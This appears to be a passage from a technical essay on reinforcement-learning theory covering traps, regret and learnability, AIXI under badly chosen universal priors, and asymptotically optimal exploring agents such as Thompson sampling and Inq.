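Now suppose that the agent has more time and can inspect the panel before pressing anything. The inspection takes k steps, during which it earns nothing, and reveals which button is good. An agent that inspects first and then presses the good button has a value of γᵏ in both worlds, so its regret is

1 − γᵏ.

For k = 10, this is about 0.096 at γ = 0.99 and 0.001 at γ = 0.9999. It goes to 0 as γ approaches 1, so the class is learnable even though one button in each world is still a fatal trap.

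The original panel is hopeless because the agent cannot observe any difference between X and Y before it acts. The inspection lets the agent see the difference before it has to choose.

A Bayes-optimal agent inspects when γᵏ exceeds the probability of the likelier world. With p = 0.9 and k = 10, the threshold is γ ≈ 0.9895, which corresponds to planning about 95 steps ahead. At γ = 0.98 the agent still presses A immediately and has a regret of 1 in Y. At γ = 0.99 it inspects, and its regret in Y drops to 0.096. If it were 99 per cent sure of X, it would have to plan about 1,000 steps ahead before inspecting became worthwhile. As long as its prior gives Y a positive probability, the agent inspects when γ is close enough to 1.

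The inspection doesn't have to be perfect. If it gives the right answer nine times out of ten and its errors are independent, the agent can repeat it and go with the majority. A more patient agent can repeat it more times with little loss from the delay, so the regret still goes to 0. But if repeating the inspection always produces the same answer, right or wrong, the agent can't reduce the error probability below 0.1. Its regret is then at least 0.1 in one of the two worlds at every γ.

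Researchers test learning algorithms on a similar problem. *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version called HeavenHell, in which the agent moves through a T-shaped grid with heaven at one end of the northern fork and hell at the other. A priest at the southern end can tell the agent which side is which, so the best policy first goes south, away from the goal. This tests whether the agent can remember what it has observed. Because the grid resets after each episode, an agent can learn the value of consulting the priest by going to hell many times. The agent at the panel has only one attempt, so it has to know beforehand that inspecting is safe.

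That knowledge has to come from the hypothesis class. Suppose the class contains both Y and a world where A is the good button and inspecting leads to Hell. The agent must press A without inspecting in that world but must not press A in Y, so the class is unlearnable again. The class of all computable environments contains worlds of both kinds, so allowing inspection does not make it learnable.

### A coin inside the world

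In another variation, there is only one world, C, and a fair coin inside it decides which button is good. The agent knows this but cannot see how the coin fell. Every policy has a value of 1/2 in C, whatever its q, so every policy has a regret of 0. Any agent therefore learns the class that contains only C.

From the agent's point of view, nothing has changed since the case where it gave X and Y equal probabilities. It has the same two buttons, the same even chance of ending up in Hell and the same evidence after pressing. In fact, C is exactly the mixture ξ of X and Y under the even prior:

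V(π, C) = ½ · V(π, X) + ½ · V(π, Y) = ½.

But the Bayesian regret is 1/2 if X and Y are separate hypotheses, and 0 if they form a single world. The only difference is whether we attribute the uncertainty to the agent's ignorance or to chance in the world. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls the first kind epistemic and the second aleatoric.

Traps also depend on this division. Kosoy defines them for finite MDPs by the highest value the agent can still attain after each action, in the limit as γ approaches 1. In each state, the actions with the highest limit are safe and all others are traps. In X, B is a trap, and in Y, A is. In C, both actions have a limit of 1/2, so neither is a trap, although half of all agents end up in Hell. Kosoy concludes that one cannot tell whether a prior contains traps from the single mixed environment alone, without knowing how the prior divides into hypotheses.

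The effect of the division on regret follows from the definitions. Adding and subtracting V*(ξ), the best value attainable in the mixture, splits the Bayesian regret into two parts:

BReg(π, w) = [V*(ξ) − V(π, ξ)] + [Σ w(μ) · V*(μ) − V*(ξ)].

The first part is what the agent loses by not being Bayes-optimal. The second is what even a Bayes-optimal agent loses because it does not know which hypothesis is true. With p = 0.9, the second part is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the first is 0 if the agent presses A and 0.8 if it presses B. If we merge the hypotheses into one world, the second part disappears and the first stays the same.

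The division therefore doesn't affect how Bayesian regret ranks policies, so Bayes-optimality doesn't need one. Learnability depends on the division because it requires the sum of both parts to go to 0. If we merge the whole prior into a single world, a policy has no regret exactly when it is Bayes-optimal, and every class becomes trivially learnable.

For a universal prior, the usual choice is to treat the program that generates the world as unknown and the probabilities it computes as chance. But C is a computable environment, so a universal prior includes it alongside X and Y. If we split C's weight equally between X and Y, the agent's forecasts and decisions would stay the same, but its Bayesian regret would rise by half the weight that C had. No observation could show which prior is right. Kosoy's proposals for repairing regret start from this freedom to choose what to treat as unknown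 and what to treat as chance.

An agent can incur regret for not finding something out, even when we treat it as chance. Suppose C also offers the ten-step inspection. At γ = 0.99, the best policy is to inspect, which has a value of 0.904, so pressing a button immediately has a regret of 0.404. As γ approaches 1, the value of inspecting approaches 1, while the value of pressing blindly stays at 1/2. Both buttons are traps until the agent has inspected the panel, even though there is only one world and a coin decides which button is fatal.

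### When decline is unavoidable

Kosoy once suggested considering only environments in which some given policy avoids traps. The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor objected that this would exclude every environment in which the second law of thermodynamics holds. Taylor understood a trap as a set of states that the agent cannot leave, and under the second law an environment cannot return from high entropy to low entropy. Kosoy replied with the definition in terms of actions, under which an unavoidable heat death does not make any action a trap.

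Kosoy conceded that this definition is not very useful for such a universe. To see why, suppose that the two-button worlds end after a million steps and that all rewards are 0 from then on. Pressing the fatal button now has a regret of

1 − γ^1,000,000.

This is almost exactly 1 for an agent that plans 10,000 steps ahead, 0.63 for one that plans a million ahead and 0.01 for one that plans a hundred million ahead. As γ approaches 1, it goes to 0 for every policy. Neither button is then a trap under the definition, and the class is learnable even by an agent that always presses A. That agent has learned nothing, and in Y it still loses all the reward it could have had. The loss looks small only because it is measured against an endless future in which no policy earns any reward.

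Kosoy responds by analysing traps at a fixed γ and calling an action a trap if it loses a substantial fraction of the value. The fatal button is then a trap again for any agent that plans much less than a million steps ahead, but some reversible mistakes become traps too. If an action leads to a place that takes 20 steps to leave and gives no reward meanwhile, the agent loses 0.64 at γ = 0.95 and 0.002 at γ = 0.9999. Even the safe inspection can be a bad idea, because at γ = 0.9 an agent loses 0.65 by going ten steps without reward, which is more than the expected loss from tossing a coin.

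*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) has the same difficulty with a condition called recoverability. An agent first follows the worst policy for some time and then switches to the best one. The environment is recoverable if the value lost by doing this goes to 0 as the switch happens later. If the agent looks further and further ahead over time, the condition holds in every finite world where the agent can always get back to the states that matter. With a fixed γ, the condition generally fails in these worlds, because a 20-step return loses the same share of the value however late it starts. Recovery would have to become faster and faster over time for the condition to hold.

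A number t in Kosoy's regret bound for delegative learning makes the comparison more exact. It measures how steeply the best attainable value changes with γ, and an agent loses at most about (1 − γ)t from a mistake that is not a trap in the limit. The value of t is 20 for the 20-step detour and a million for the buttons in the world that ends. Pressing the wrong button is therefore formally a recoverable mistake, but it can make an agent lose nearly everything unless the agent plans well over a million steps ahead. At a fixed γ, the possible loss depends on how t compares with the agent's horizon. Kosoy compares this to the analysis of algorithms, which usually starts with how running time grows as inputs get longer, although the inputs people care about have a particular size.

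## AIXI with a badly chosen prior

A Bayes-optimal agent at the two-button panel must rely on its prior alone, because it can learn nothing before the press that decides the outcome. AIXI is in the same position whenever an action it has never tried might be a trap. Its prior depends on the reference computer that determines program lengths, and Hutter's definition doesn't specify which one to use. The choice matters little in the long run for an agent that only makes predictions, but it can make an agent that acts follow an absurd policy forever.

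### Why prediction tolerates the choice

AIXI forecasts using Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It predicts the next symbol of a sequence by averaging over all computable sources, weighted by a universal prior. Such forecasts can be scored by log loss, which is −log₂ p bits if the forecaster gave probability p to the symbol that came up. The loss is 1 bit for a fifty-fifty guess and almost zero for a confident correct forecast.

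The mixture ξ gives every sequence at least w(μ) times the probability that the source μ gives it, because μ is one of the terms in the average. From this, Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, derives a bound that holds on every sequence, however long:

(loss of ξ) − (loss of μ) ≤ −log₂ w(μ).

If the true source has a weight of 2^(−20), the mixture loses at most 20 bits more over all time than a forecaster who knew the source from the start, so the extra loss per symbol goes to 0.

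A different reference computer changes the weights, but only by a bounded factor. Any universal computer can run another's programs if it first reads a compiler that translates them. A 10-bit compiler lowers each weight by at most a factor of 1,024, so the bound rises from 20 bits to 30. Legg and Hutter rely on this when they call Kolmogorov complexity nearly independent of the reference computer, and they expect the compiler to be short for any reasonable computer. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists in this field prove only results that hold for every universal computer and regard the choice among them as largely insignificant.

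Sterkenburg warns that the constant in "up to a constant" can matter. For two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per symbol goes to zero as a sequence gets longer. But for a given sequence, the difference can be arbitrarily large, depending on the choice of machines. A forecaster with a bad machine still recovers eventually, because the total extra loss is finite once the machine is fixed.

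This recovery depends on the forecaster seeing the next symbol whatever it predicted. An agent sees only the consequences of what it does. Learning about the outcomes of one's own policy is called on-policy learning, and learning about actions one does not take is called off-policy learning. Hutter's guarantee for AIXI covers only the first kind. If V(π, ξ | h) is the value that the mixture expects from policy π after history h, and π is the policy that AIXI follows, then with probability 1

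V(π, ξ | h) − V(π, μ | h) → 0

as the history grows. AIXI comes to know what its own behaviour is worth in the true world μ, but it may stay wrong about everything else. A lever player who never leaves the left lever is in this state: the player is right about the left lever and may be wrong about the right one forever.

### A prior that enforces a policy

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how harmful this gap can be. They start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and any computable policy π, however foolish, and construct an environment ν. While the agent follows π, ν produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ. The first time the agent deviates from π, ν becomes Hell, where the reward is 0 forever.

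This world is a legitimate hypothesis. Leike and Hutter use a class slightly wider than the computable environments, which also includes environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. The mixture ξ belongs to that class, and so does ν. A universal prior therefore gives ν some weight already, and nothing in the definition prevents a prior from giving it much more. The new mixture is

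ξ′ = ν/(1 + ε) + εξ/(1 + ε),

where ε is a small positive number. (Leike and Hutter use the weights 1/2 and ε/2, which have the same ratio.) Since ξ′ contains a share of ξ, it still gives every hypothesis a positive weight, so the prior is universal. Leike and Hutter call it the dogmatic prior because it makes AIXI conform to π as if to an ideology.

Now let AIXI follow π for a while and observe a history h. Both ν and ξ gave this history the same probability, so ξ′ did too, and Bayes' rule leaves the weights where they were:

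w(ν | h) = [1/(1 + ε)] · ν(h)/ξ′(h) = 1/(1 + ε).

For ε = 0.1, the weight of ν starts at 10/11 (about 0.91) and is still 0.91 after a billion steps.

If AIXI continues with π at a given step, its expected value is V(π, ξ | h) under both parts of the mixture. If it deviates, it gets 0 in ν and at most 1 otherwise, so deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε) = 1/11, or about 0.091. AIXI therefore keeps following π as long as π's expected value under the ordinary mixture is above 0.1.

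Suppose that π is to do nothing, and that in the true environment doing nothing earns 0.2 per step and working earns 1. The ordinary mixture's predicted reward for doing nothing soon approaches 0.2. If the prediction is too low in the first few steps, a smaller ε keeps the agent idle through those as well. AIXI then stays idle forever with a regret of 0.8, even though it accurately predicts the reward it receives.

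The operators could get the agent to work by lowering the reward for idleness. If they cut it to 0.01, AIXI will try working once the ordinary mixture expects work to earn more than 0.11, because a one-in-eleven chance of that is worth more than staying idle. The first reward above 0 after the deviation disproves ν. But with a much smaller ε, the operators would have to cut the reward much closer to 0. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's post *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* remarked that they might never manage it, since an occasional stray reward, caused by a cosmic ray for instance, could be enough to keep the agent idle.

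Armstrong's post reduces the argument to two worlds. In both, the output 0 earns a reward of ε. Any other output leads to Heaven in one world and Hell in the other. If the prior makes Hell more than 1/ε times as likely as Heaven, AIXI outputs 0 forever and never finds out which world it is in. This setup is the two-button panel with the option of staying put for a small reward.

With the dogmatic prior, planning further ahead doesn't help. A lever player who looked far enough ahead always found it worthwhile to try the other lever, because the trial took only a few steps. But the bound on the value of deviating from π does not contain γ, so an agent that plans a billion steps ahead follows π as closely as one that plans a hundred. Leike and Hutter even describe a case in which short-sightedness helps. The agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it guesses correctly, and π guesses one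 bit in three correctly. A far-sighted AIXI with the dogmatic prior follows π and earns an average of 1/3 per bit, although random guessing would earn 1/2. An AIXI that considers only the next reward eventually deviates from π. Once it has learned enough of the sequence to see that π's next guess is almost certainly wrong, it loses nothing by guessing differently, and the reward for the correct guess disproves ν.

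The prior can also keep AIXI on a poor lever in a bandit problem, or in a loop in an MDP, as long as the lever or loop gives some reward. This does not contradict the linking theorem, because AIXI's class is unlearnable. If the class contains only ergodic MDPs, in which the agent keeps returning to every state, the Bayes-optimal policy becomes optimal as the agent looks further and further ahead, whatever positive weights the prior has. The prior then affects only how long learning takes, much as it does in prediction. It can do lasting harm only in classes where no agent can meet the regret standard.

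Kosoy uses the term "Bayesian paranoia" for the fear that any untried action may be a trap. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists the dogmatic prior among AIXI's problems and recommends adding exploration to mitigate the problem.

### A prior that makes every policy optimal

The dogmatic prior favors one policy. Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior, under which an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps has no reason to prefer one policy over another.

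Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. The reference computer for this prior reads the first m bits of every program as a key and the rest as an ordinary program. If the kth bit of the key is 1, it swaps the agent's kth action for the other one before passing it to the program. All keys have the same length, so the prior gives all 2^m keys equal weight for each ordinary program. Whatever the agent does, the program therefore receives a sequence of fair coin tosses. The agent can't learn the key by experimenting, because each bit affects only one step. The rewards within its lifetime therefore have the same distribution under every policy, so all policies are Bayes-optimal and AIXI's actions depend only on how it breaks ties.

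This failure is less alarming than the dogmatic one because it requires a computer built for a particular m, on which no program is shorter than m bits, and it disappears if the same agent has a long enough lifetime. Solomonoff induction has a similar weakness in prediction. On a deterministic sequence, it makes at most about as many errors as there are bits in the shortest program for the sequence, so if that program is longer than m bits, the bound allows an error at each of the first m symbols.

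A finite lifetime also strengthens the dogmatic construction. For any policy, even an uncomputable one, some universal prior makes that policy's actions the only optimal ones until the agent's life ends. Leike later added a Gödel prior, which prevents AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time and program length, from taking any action.

### What happens to the intelligence measure

Leike and Hutter restore the discounting that the Legg-Hutter measure left out, so a policy's score is its value in the mixture, V(π, ξ).

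Legg and Hutter meant this number to rank all kinds of agents. One of their examples is a simple learner that keeps statistics on the rewards that follow each pair of observation and action. It takes the action with the best record 90 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise. They argue that it scores higher than an agent that acts entirely at random, because almost every world has some regularity it can use. It also scores higher than Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which excels in one complex world of little weight and misses even trivial regularities elsewhere.

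No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because the class includes worlds that always give a reward of 1 and worlds that always give 0, whatever the agent does. AIXI gets the highest score if it uses the same prior as the measure, and an agent that uses that prior to minimise expected reward gets the lowest. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats the highest score as the upper limit of intelligence.

Leike and Hutter show that almost any scores are possible when the agent and the measure use different universal priors. Suppose first that the measure is fixed. The reward minimiser is not computable, but a computer can store its first k moves for every possible history in a table and act arbitrarily afterwards. At γ = 0.99, a table covering 459 steps brings the score within 0.01 of the minimum, though the table would be far too large to build. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for this table's policy also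 scores close to the minimum.

The measure can also be rigged against a given AIXI. We can build a world where its first action leads to Hell and every other first action leads to Heaven. If this world gets 99 per cent of the weight and the rest is divided as before, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99.

Finally, if intelligence is measured with the dogmatic prior for a computable policy, that policy's score can be made arbitrarily close to the maximum. One can therefore choose a universal prior that ranks Deep Blue among the most intelligent agents, or one that makes doing nothing the best policy. Legg and Hutter's ranking of their examples thus depends on an assumption about the universal Turing machine that is not part of their definition.

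A policy is Pareto-optimal if no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This criterion avoids the choice of prior because it uses no weights, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy satisfies it in the class of all computable environments. If a rival does better than a policy π in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. Another environment reproduces that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it does not. The rival does worse than π there, so it does not dominate π. This environment is computable even if π is not, because its program has to specify only one finite history and one action. An agent that always does nothing is therefore Pareto-optimal, and so is one that minimises reward.

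Leike and Hutter conclude that every remaining optimality property of AIXI is either trivial or dependent on the choice of universal Turing machine, so AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

### The search for a natural machine

One objection is that nobody would use such a prior by accident. In the discussion under Armstrong's post, some participants suspected that the problem arises only with a language designed to cause it, and that an ordinary language such as C++ would be safe, but none of them had a proof.

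Turning this suspicion into a criterion is difficult. Hutter had suggested requiring short compilers between the chosen machine and some reference machine, so that each can run the other's programs with few extra bits. This would exclude the indifference prior, whose machine needs m extra bits to run ordinary programs, or a million bits for a lifetime of a million steps. But by Leike and Hutter's estimate, the machine behind the dogmatic prior needs only log₂(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up, which is 4 bits for ε = 0.1. The compiler in the other direction is also short if π is as simple as doing nothing. A criterion strict enough to reject a 4-bit difference would also treat most ordinary programming languages as too different from one another. For a forecaster, the same 4 bits would add at most 4 bits to its total log loss.

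Requiring short compilers also presupposes a reference machine, which must itself be chosen. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by using the probability that one universal machine simulates another, which depends on the length of the compiler. He looked for a distribution over machines that such simulation leaves unchanged, but none exists.

Averaging over all universal machines doesn't remove the arbitrary choice either. It only moves the choice from the machine to the weights on machines. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, studies a forecaster that is uncertain about the machine and gives every universal machine some weight. He proves that the resulting average is another universal prior, and that every universal prior is such an average for some choice of weights. He takes this as a partial answer to Hutter's question about natural machines, because if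 some group of machines is especially suitable for induction, one can't single it out while leaving the weights arbitrary.

A symmetric prior can offset the threat of Hell, but a small change to ν restores the threat in some worlds. Leike and Hutter mention priors under which random actions score exactly 1/2. One way to get such a prior is to give each world the same weight as its mirror image, in which every reward r becomes 1 − r. The mirror image of ν sends deviators to Heaven. If ξ is symmetric too, the agent can't tell ν from its mirror image while it follows π, so it has as much reason to expect Heaven as Hell if it deviates. At ε = 0.1, deviating is then worth up to 0.55, and the agent no longer sticks to a policy that earns 0.2. But if ν is changed so that its first reward is always 1, its mirror image always starts with a reward of 0, and the first observation rules out one of the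 two. In any world that starts with a reward of 1, the threat of Hell is then back almost in full.

Sterkenburg doubts that any purely theoretical argument could pick out one machine. Every universal prior has the same guarantee for prediction, so a case for one of them must rest on something else. It then seems to be an argument for a particular inductive bias, an assumption that helps in some worlds and hurts in others. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) likewise supports Legg and Hutter's idea of measuring intelligence by the quality of decisions across many environments, but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor for the weights. A natural machine may still be found, but until then we can infer very little about how an agent will act from the fact that its prior is universal.

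### Washing the prior out

A commenter on Armstrong's post thought it was misguided to search for a correct prior, and proposed that the agent start with a phase of pure learning. The operators would override its controls to make it produce many different outputs, and the agent would update on the results. After a long enough phase, all universal priors should lead to similar beliefs, although a very bad prior would require an extremely long phase.

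If the operators force the agent to deviate by working for one step and it receives a reward, the weight of ν drops from 0.91 to 0. But the learning phase can correct only the beliefs it tests. Suppose that in a variant of ν, the agent goes to Hell only if it deviates after the first million steps. During a learning phase of a million steps, this variant's predictions match those of the ordinary mixture whatever the operators make the agent do, so its weight doesn't change.

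Another participant raised the opposite danger, a prior that makes the agent too bold. Such a prior might give a large weight to a world just like ours except that wonderful things happen if somebody blows up the sun. No training phase will include that experiment, so the agent would leave training still believing this. On this view, forced exploration is unnecessary with a good prior, because the agent already explores sensibly, and doesn't help enough with a bad one. The training phase would be useful for priors in between, which reliably become good after a known amount of forced exploration, but the participant knew of no proposal for such a prior.

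The same participant doubted that a minimum rate of exploration could replace a good prior. Suppose two theories of physics fit all the data so far, and the only experiment that could distinguish them would destroy the universe if the first is true. The decision to run the experiment has to depend on how probable the first theory is.

Young's forecaster also has a learning phase, in which it adjusts its weights on machines as it reads a collection of sequences. Its average extra loss per sequence goes to 0 as the collection grows. This works because the collection comes from the same source as the sequences the forecaster will predict later. But an agent starts to choose its own actions when its training phase ends, and it may then get into situations unlike any in its training.

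### Whether induction can do without a subjective ranking

One might also reply that dependence on a prior is not a defect, since nobody can learn without one. *Subjectivity in Inductive Inference* (Gilboa and Samuelson, 2011) proves a version of this claim. In its model, an agent predicts one bit per period and earns 1 for each correct prediction. The agent chooses among countably many deterministic theories, and every finite history fits at least one of them.

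An agent that judges theories only by their fit to the data earns 1/2 on average, no better than chance. After every history, some of the theories that fit perfectly predict a 0 and others predict a 1, so the agent has no basis for preferring either group.

Suppose the agent ranks the theories before seeing any data and always uses the highest-ranked one that still fits. If every theory has only finitely many others ranked level with it or above it, the agent's average payoff rises to 1, whatever the true theory is. It discards wrong theories until it reaches the true one, or one that makes the same predictions, and never switches again. The condition is necessary because some rankings put infinitely many theories ahead of the true one. For example, an agent that always prefers the theory with the earlier 1s will predict 1 forever in a world that produces only 0s, and earn nothing.

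Under this condition, how the theories are ranked hardly matters. Ranking them by simplicity works, and so does any Bayesian prior that gives every theory a positive probability. This is a good defence of universal priors for forecasting. The choice of universal machine is subjective, but some subjective choice is unavoidable and almost any works.

Gilboa and Samuelson's conclusion does not carry over to AIXI, because they study only learning without experiments. Their agent's predictions don't influence the data, so every wrong theory that matters eventually conflicts with what the agent observes. A dogmatic prior also gives every hypothesis a positive weight, but the hypothesis it weights most heavily, that deviating leads to Hell, predicts everything an agent that never deviates will see as well as the ordinary mixture does. By Gilboa and Samuelson's standard, an agent that relies on this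 hypothesis can forecast perfectly, yet it will never find out what it could have earned by acting differently.

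## Agents built to keep exploring

Several researchers have designed agents that overcome a bad prior by never ceasing to explore. They judge these agents by asymptotic optimality, which requires an agent to act almost optimally in the long run in any environment. Leike considered it the only non-trivial, achievable standard for agents in general environments that does not depend on a prior.

### Judging an agent from where it stands

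Let h be the history up to step t. From there, the agent's policy π has the value V(π, μ | h), and the best policy has the value V*(μ | h). The difference is the agent's current gap:

gap = V*(μ | h) − V(π, μ | h).

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defined two versions of the standard. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the gap goes to 0 with probability 1 as t grows. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the same holds for the average gap over the first t steps. Later work added optimality in mean, which requires the expected gap at step t to go to 0.

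Suppose one lever always pays 1 and another always pays nothing, and an agent pulls the bad lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes 20 mistakes in the first million steps. Its average gap goes to 0, so it is weakly optimal. But its gap is at least 1 − γ at every mistake (0.1 when γ = 0.9), so it is not strongly optimal. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* uses this example to show that an agent can have very low regret even though its gap does not converge to 0.

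An agent can also have no gap and still have large regret. At the two-button panel, every policy is strongly optimal, because nothing the agent does after the first press matters. Yet an agent in Hell has a regret of 1. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this problem and think it is probably unavoidable for learning agents in worlds with traps.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments. Orseau refuted this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010). The dogmatic prior was a deliberately bad choice, but Orseau's result holds for every fixed prior, so choosing a different reference computer doesn't avoid it.

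Leike's version of the proof uses a deterministic world in which the agent earns 1/2 per step at home and nothing on an expedition. If it leaves at step t, it returns only when the remaining discount weight has fallen to 1/t of its value at departure. At γ = 0.99, an expedition takes 688 steps if it starts at step 1,000 and 1,375 if it starts at step 1,000,000.

Suppose that AIXI went on such expeditions forever. Each time it left, its policy would be worth at most 1/t. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own behaviour, so its estimate of that value would then also approach 0. But the world μ is deterministic and fits all the observations, so AIXI never gives it less than its original weight w(μ). AIXI can therefore always expect at least w(μ)/2 from staying at home, and it would not choose a policy that it expects to be worth less, so it leaves home only finitely many times.

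A second world is identical to the first until AIXI has given up exploring. After that, the action that used to start an expedition gives a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI never takes it again, so its gap stays at 1/2 forever. Orseau calls this the good enough effect, because the agent decides that its current strategy is good enough and that further exploration is not worthwhile.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a smaller example. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 before some step i, unknown to the agent, and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action never giving a reward, and 1/4 to it giving one from the start. At γ = 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100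 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to 1/103. The expected value of another attempt is then at most 0.456, which is less than the 0.5 from the first action, so the agent never tries again. If i is 101, the agent gets half the reward it could have had from then on.

This class is still learnable in the regret sense, as γ approaches 1. An agent can make a single attempt at about step 1/√(1 − γ), which is step 100 at γ = 0.9999, and then keep to the better action. Its regret goes to 0 for every i. By the linking theorem, the Bayes-optimal agents also learn the class. Each of them eventually stops trying, but the more patient ones can stop later. At γ = 0.9, the calculation rules out further attempts after a failure at step 9 or later, while at γ = 0.9999 it does so only from about step 10,000. These agents therefore meet the regret standard without being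 asymptotically optimal.

### What the 2011 impossibility covers

Lattimore and Hutter concluded that no agent can be strongly optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments if the discount weights are computable. In their proof, the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. At γ = 0.99, an agent about to play down 29 times in a row falls at least 1/8 short of the optimal value, so a strongly optimal agent must stop doing this after some step T. The proof then changes the environment so that, once the agent plays down 29 times in a row after step T, every further down gives a reward of 1. The agent never discovers this, so its value stays at 1/2 or less, while switching to down would have a value of at least 3/4.

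Leike stresses that this argument applies only to deterministic policies. If a deterministic agent is about to play down 29 times, it is certain to incur the full loss. A randomised agent may have only a small probability of doing so, and because its gap is an average over its own future coin tosses, the gap can go to 0 even if the agent never stops exploring. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores less and less often, but its expected number of explorations, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit. There is then no last exploration after which the world can be changed to complete the proof.

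A second result is that any agent that is weakly or strongly optimal in every computable environment is incomputable, like AIXI. For any computable deterministic policy, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent departs from that policy, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy always has a gap of 1, so it is not even weakly optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, note that a small change extends the argument to randomised policies.

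Weak optimality is attainable for a constant γ if the agent doesn't have to be computable. Lattimore and Hutter's agent works through a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts as if the first one that fits its observations were the true one. At step n, it also has a probability of 1/n of starting a burst of about log n random actions. Over a million steps, it starts about 14 bursts of at most 15 steps each. The agent eventually settles on one environment from the list. If that environment kept leading it to bad decisions, infinitely many bursts would start when a better policy was available. Each burst that is long enough has the same positive probability of following the better policy by chance, so one would eventually expose the error.

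This no longer works if the agent looks ever further ahead as it ages. Lattimore and Hutter consider discount weights of 1/(k(k + 1)) for step k, so at any step k, half of the remaining weight lies at step 2k or later. To learn whether a long run of some action unlocks anything, the agent has to explore for about as long as it has already lived. If it keeps exploring this way, its average gap never goes to 0. No deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal with these weights.

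### Letting chance decide when to explore

In general environments, a Thompson sampling agent draws an environment from its posterior and follows the optimal policy for it until only a small share of the discount weight remains, then draws again. This share shrinks over time. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* proves that the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class that contains the true environment, whatever the discount weights.

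Leike explains the result by sorting the hypotheses into three groups. The agent acts well when it draws a hypothesis whose best policy is nearly optimal in the true environment. If it draws one that predicts too much reward, it earns less than predicted and learns from the difference. Hypotheses that predict too little reward may survive while the agent follows their best policies, but they lose weight whenever the agent draws a good hypothesis and earns more than they predicted. The true environment never loses all its weight, so the agent keeps drawing good hypotheses.

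Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1, AIXI always obeys the threat of Hell as long as the prescribed policy earns enough, whereas a Thompson sampling agent draws some other environment about one time in eleven. The first time such a draw makes the agent depart from the prescribed policy and earn a reward, that reward disproves the threat.

This exploration can greatly reduce the reward the agent expects under its own prior. Suppose there are 1,001 levers. The first always gives a reward of 0.999, one of the others always gives 1, and the rest give nothing. The agent considers each of the other 1,000 equally likely to be the best. At γ = 0.99, the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the first lever, and over 1,000 steps it gets 1 less in total than it would by always pulling the best one. Thompson sampling searches for the best lever and gets about 500 less.

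Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because it commits to each draw. In one counterexample, the agent earns 1/2 per step at home, and there may be a better place two steps away that opens only at some later time. The agent can never rule this out, so it keeps leaving home to check. If there is nothing to find, it should turn back after the first step, but it goes on. Its value therefore falls short of the optimal value by at least (γ − γ²)/2, or 0.045 at γ = 0.9, infinitely often.

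Cohen and colleagues (2019) solved the problem with an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq considers expeditions of every length m and prefers those from which it expects to learn most. It measures learning by how much its probabilities for the hypotheses would change. At each step, it follows a given expedition with probability

min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η · (expected information gain)},

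where η is a positive constant. Otherwise it takes the Bayes-optimal action. Inq tosses again before every step of an expedition. For a three-step expedition the probability is at most 1/36 per step, so Inq completes it with probability at most 1/46,656. This looks inefficient, but an agent that bound itself to long expeditions would open a large gap each time it set out.

Tying exploration to information also avoids the weakness of a fixed schedule. If an agent explores independently with probability 1/t at each step, it explores for 29 steps in a row only finitely many times, because the probabilities of these runs have a finite sum. Inq's probability of exploring does not shrink toward zero as long as there is something to learn.

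The proof that Inq is strongly optimal starts from a prior with finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount of information to gain. Inq has some chance of completing every expedition, so if the expected gain from the most informative ones did not go to 0, Inq would eventually collect more than that amount. The expected gain must therefore go to 0, and the probability of exploring goes to 0 with it. When no expedition would give Inq more information, its forecasts for every course of action over the next m steps are nearly correct. The Bayes-optimal action is then nearly optimal in the true environment, and Inq almost always takes it.

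The result requires a bounded horizon, which a constant γ provides. Inq's forecasts eventually become accurate for any fixed number of steps ahead, but if its horizon grew, Inq might need to forecast further ahead than it had learned to do accurately. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

An approximate version of Inq was also tested in 20-by-20 grids with no traps, where one cell gave a reward with probability 0.75. It did about as well as BayesExp and better than Thompson sampling. BayesExp is a weakly optimal agent that explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn enough. The agents planned only six steps ahead, and Thompson sampling often drew a grid in which the rewarding cell was farther away than that. It then moved at random instead of visiting new cells.

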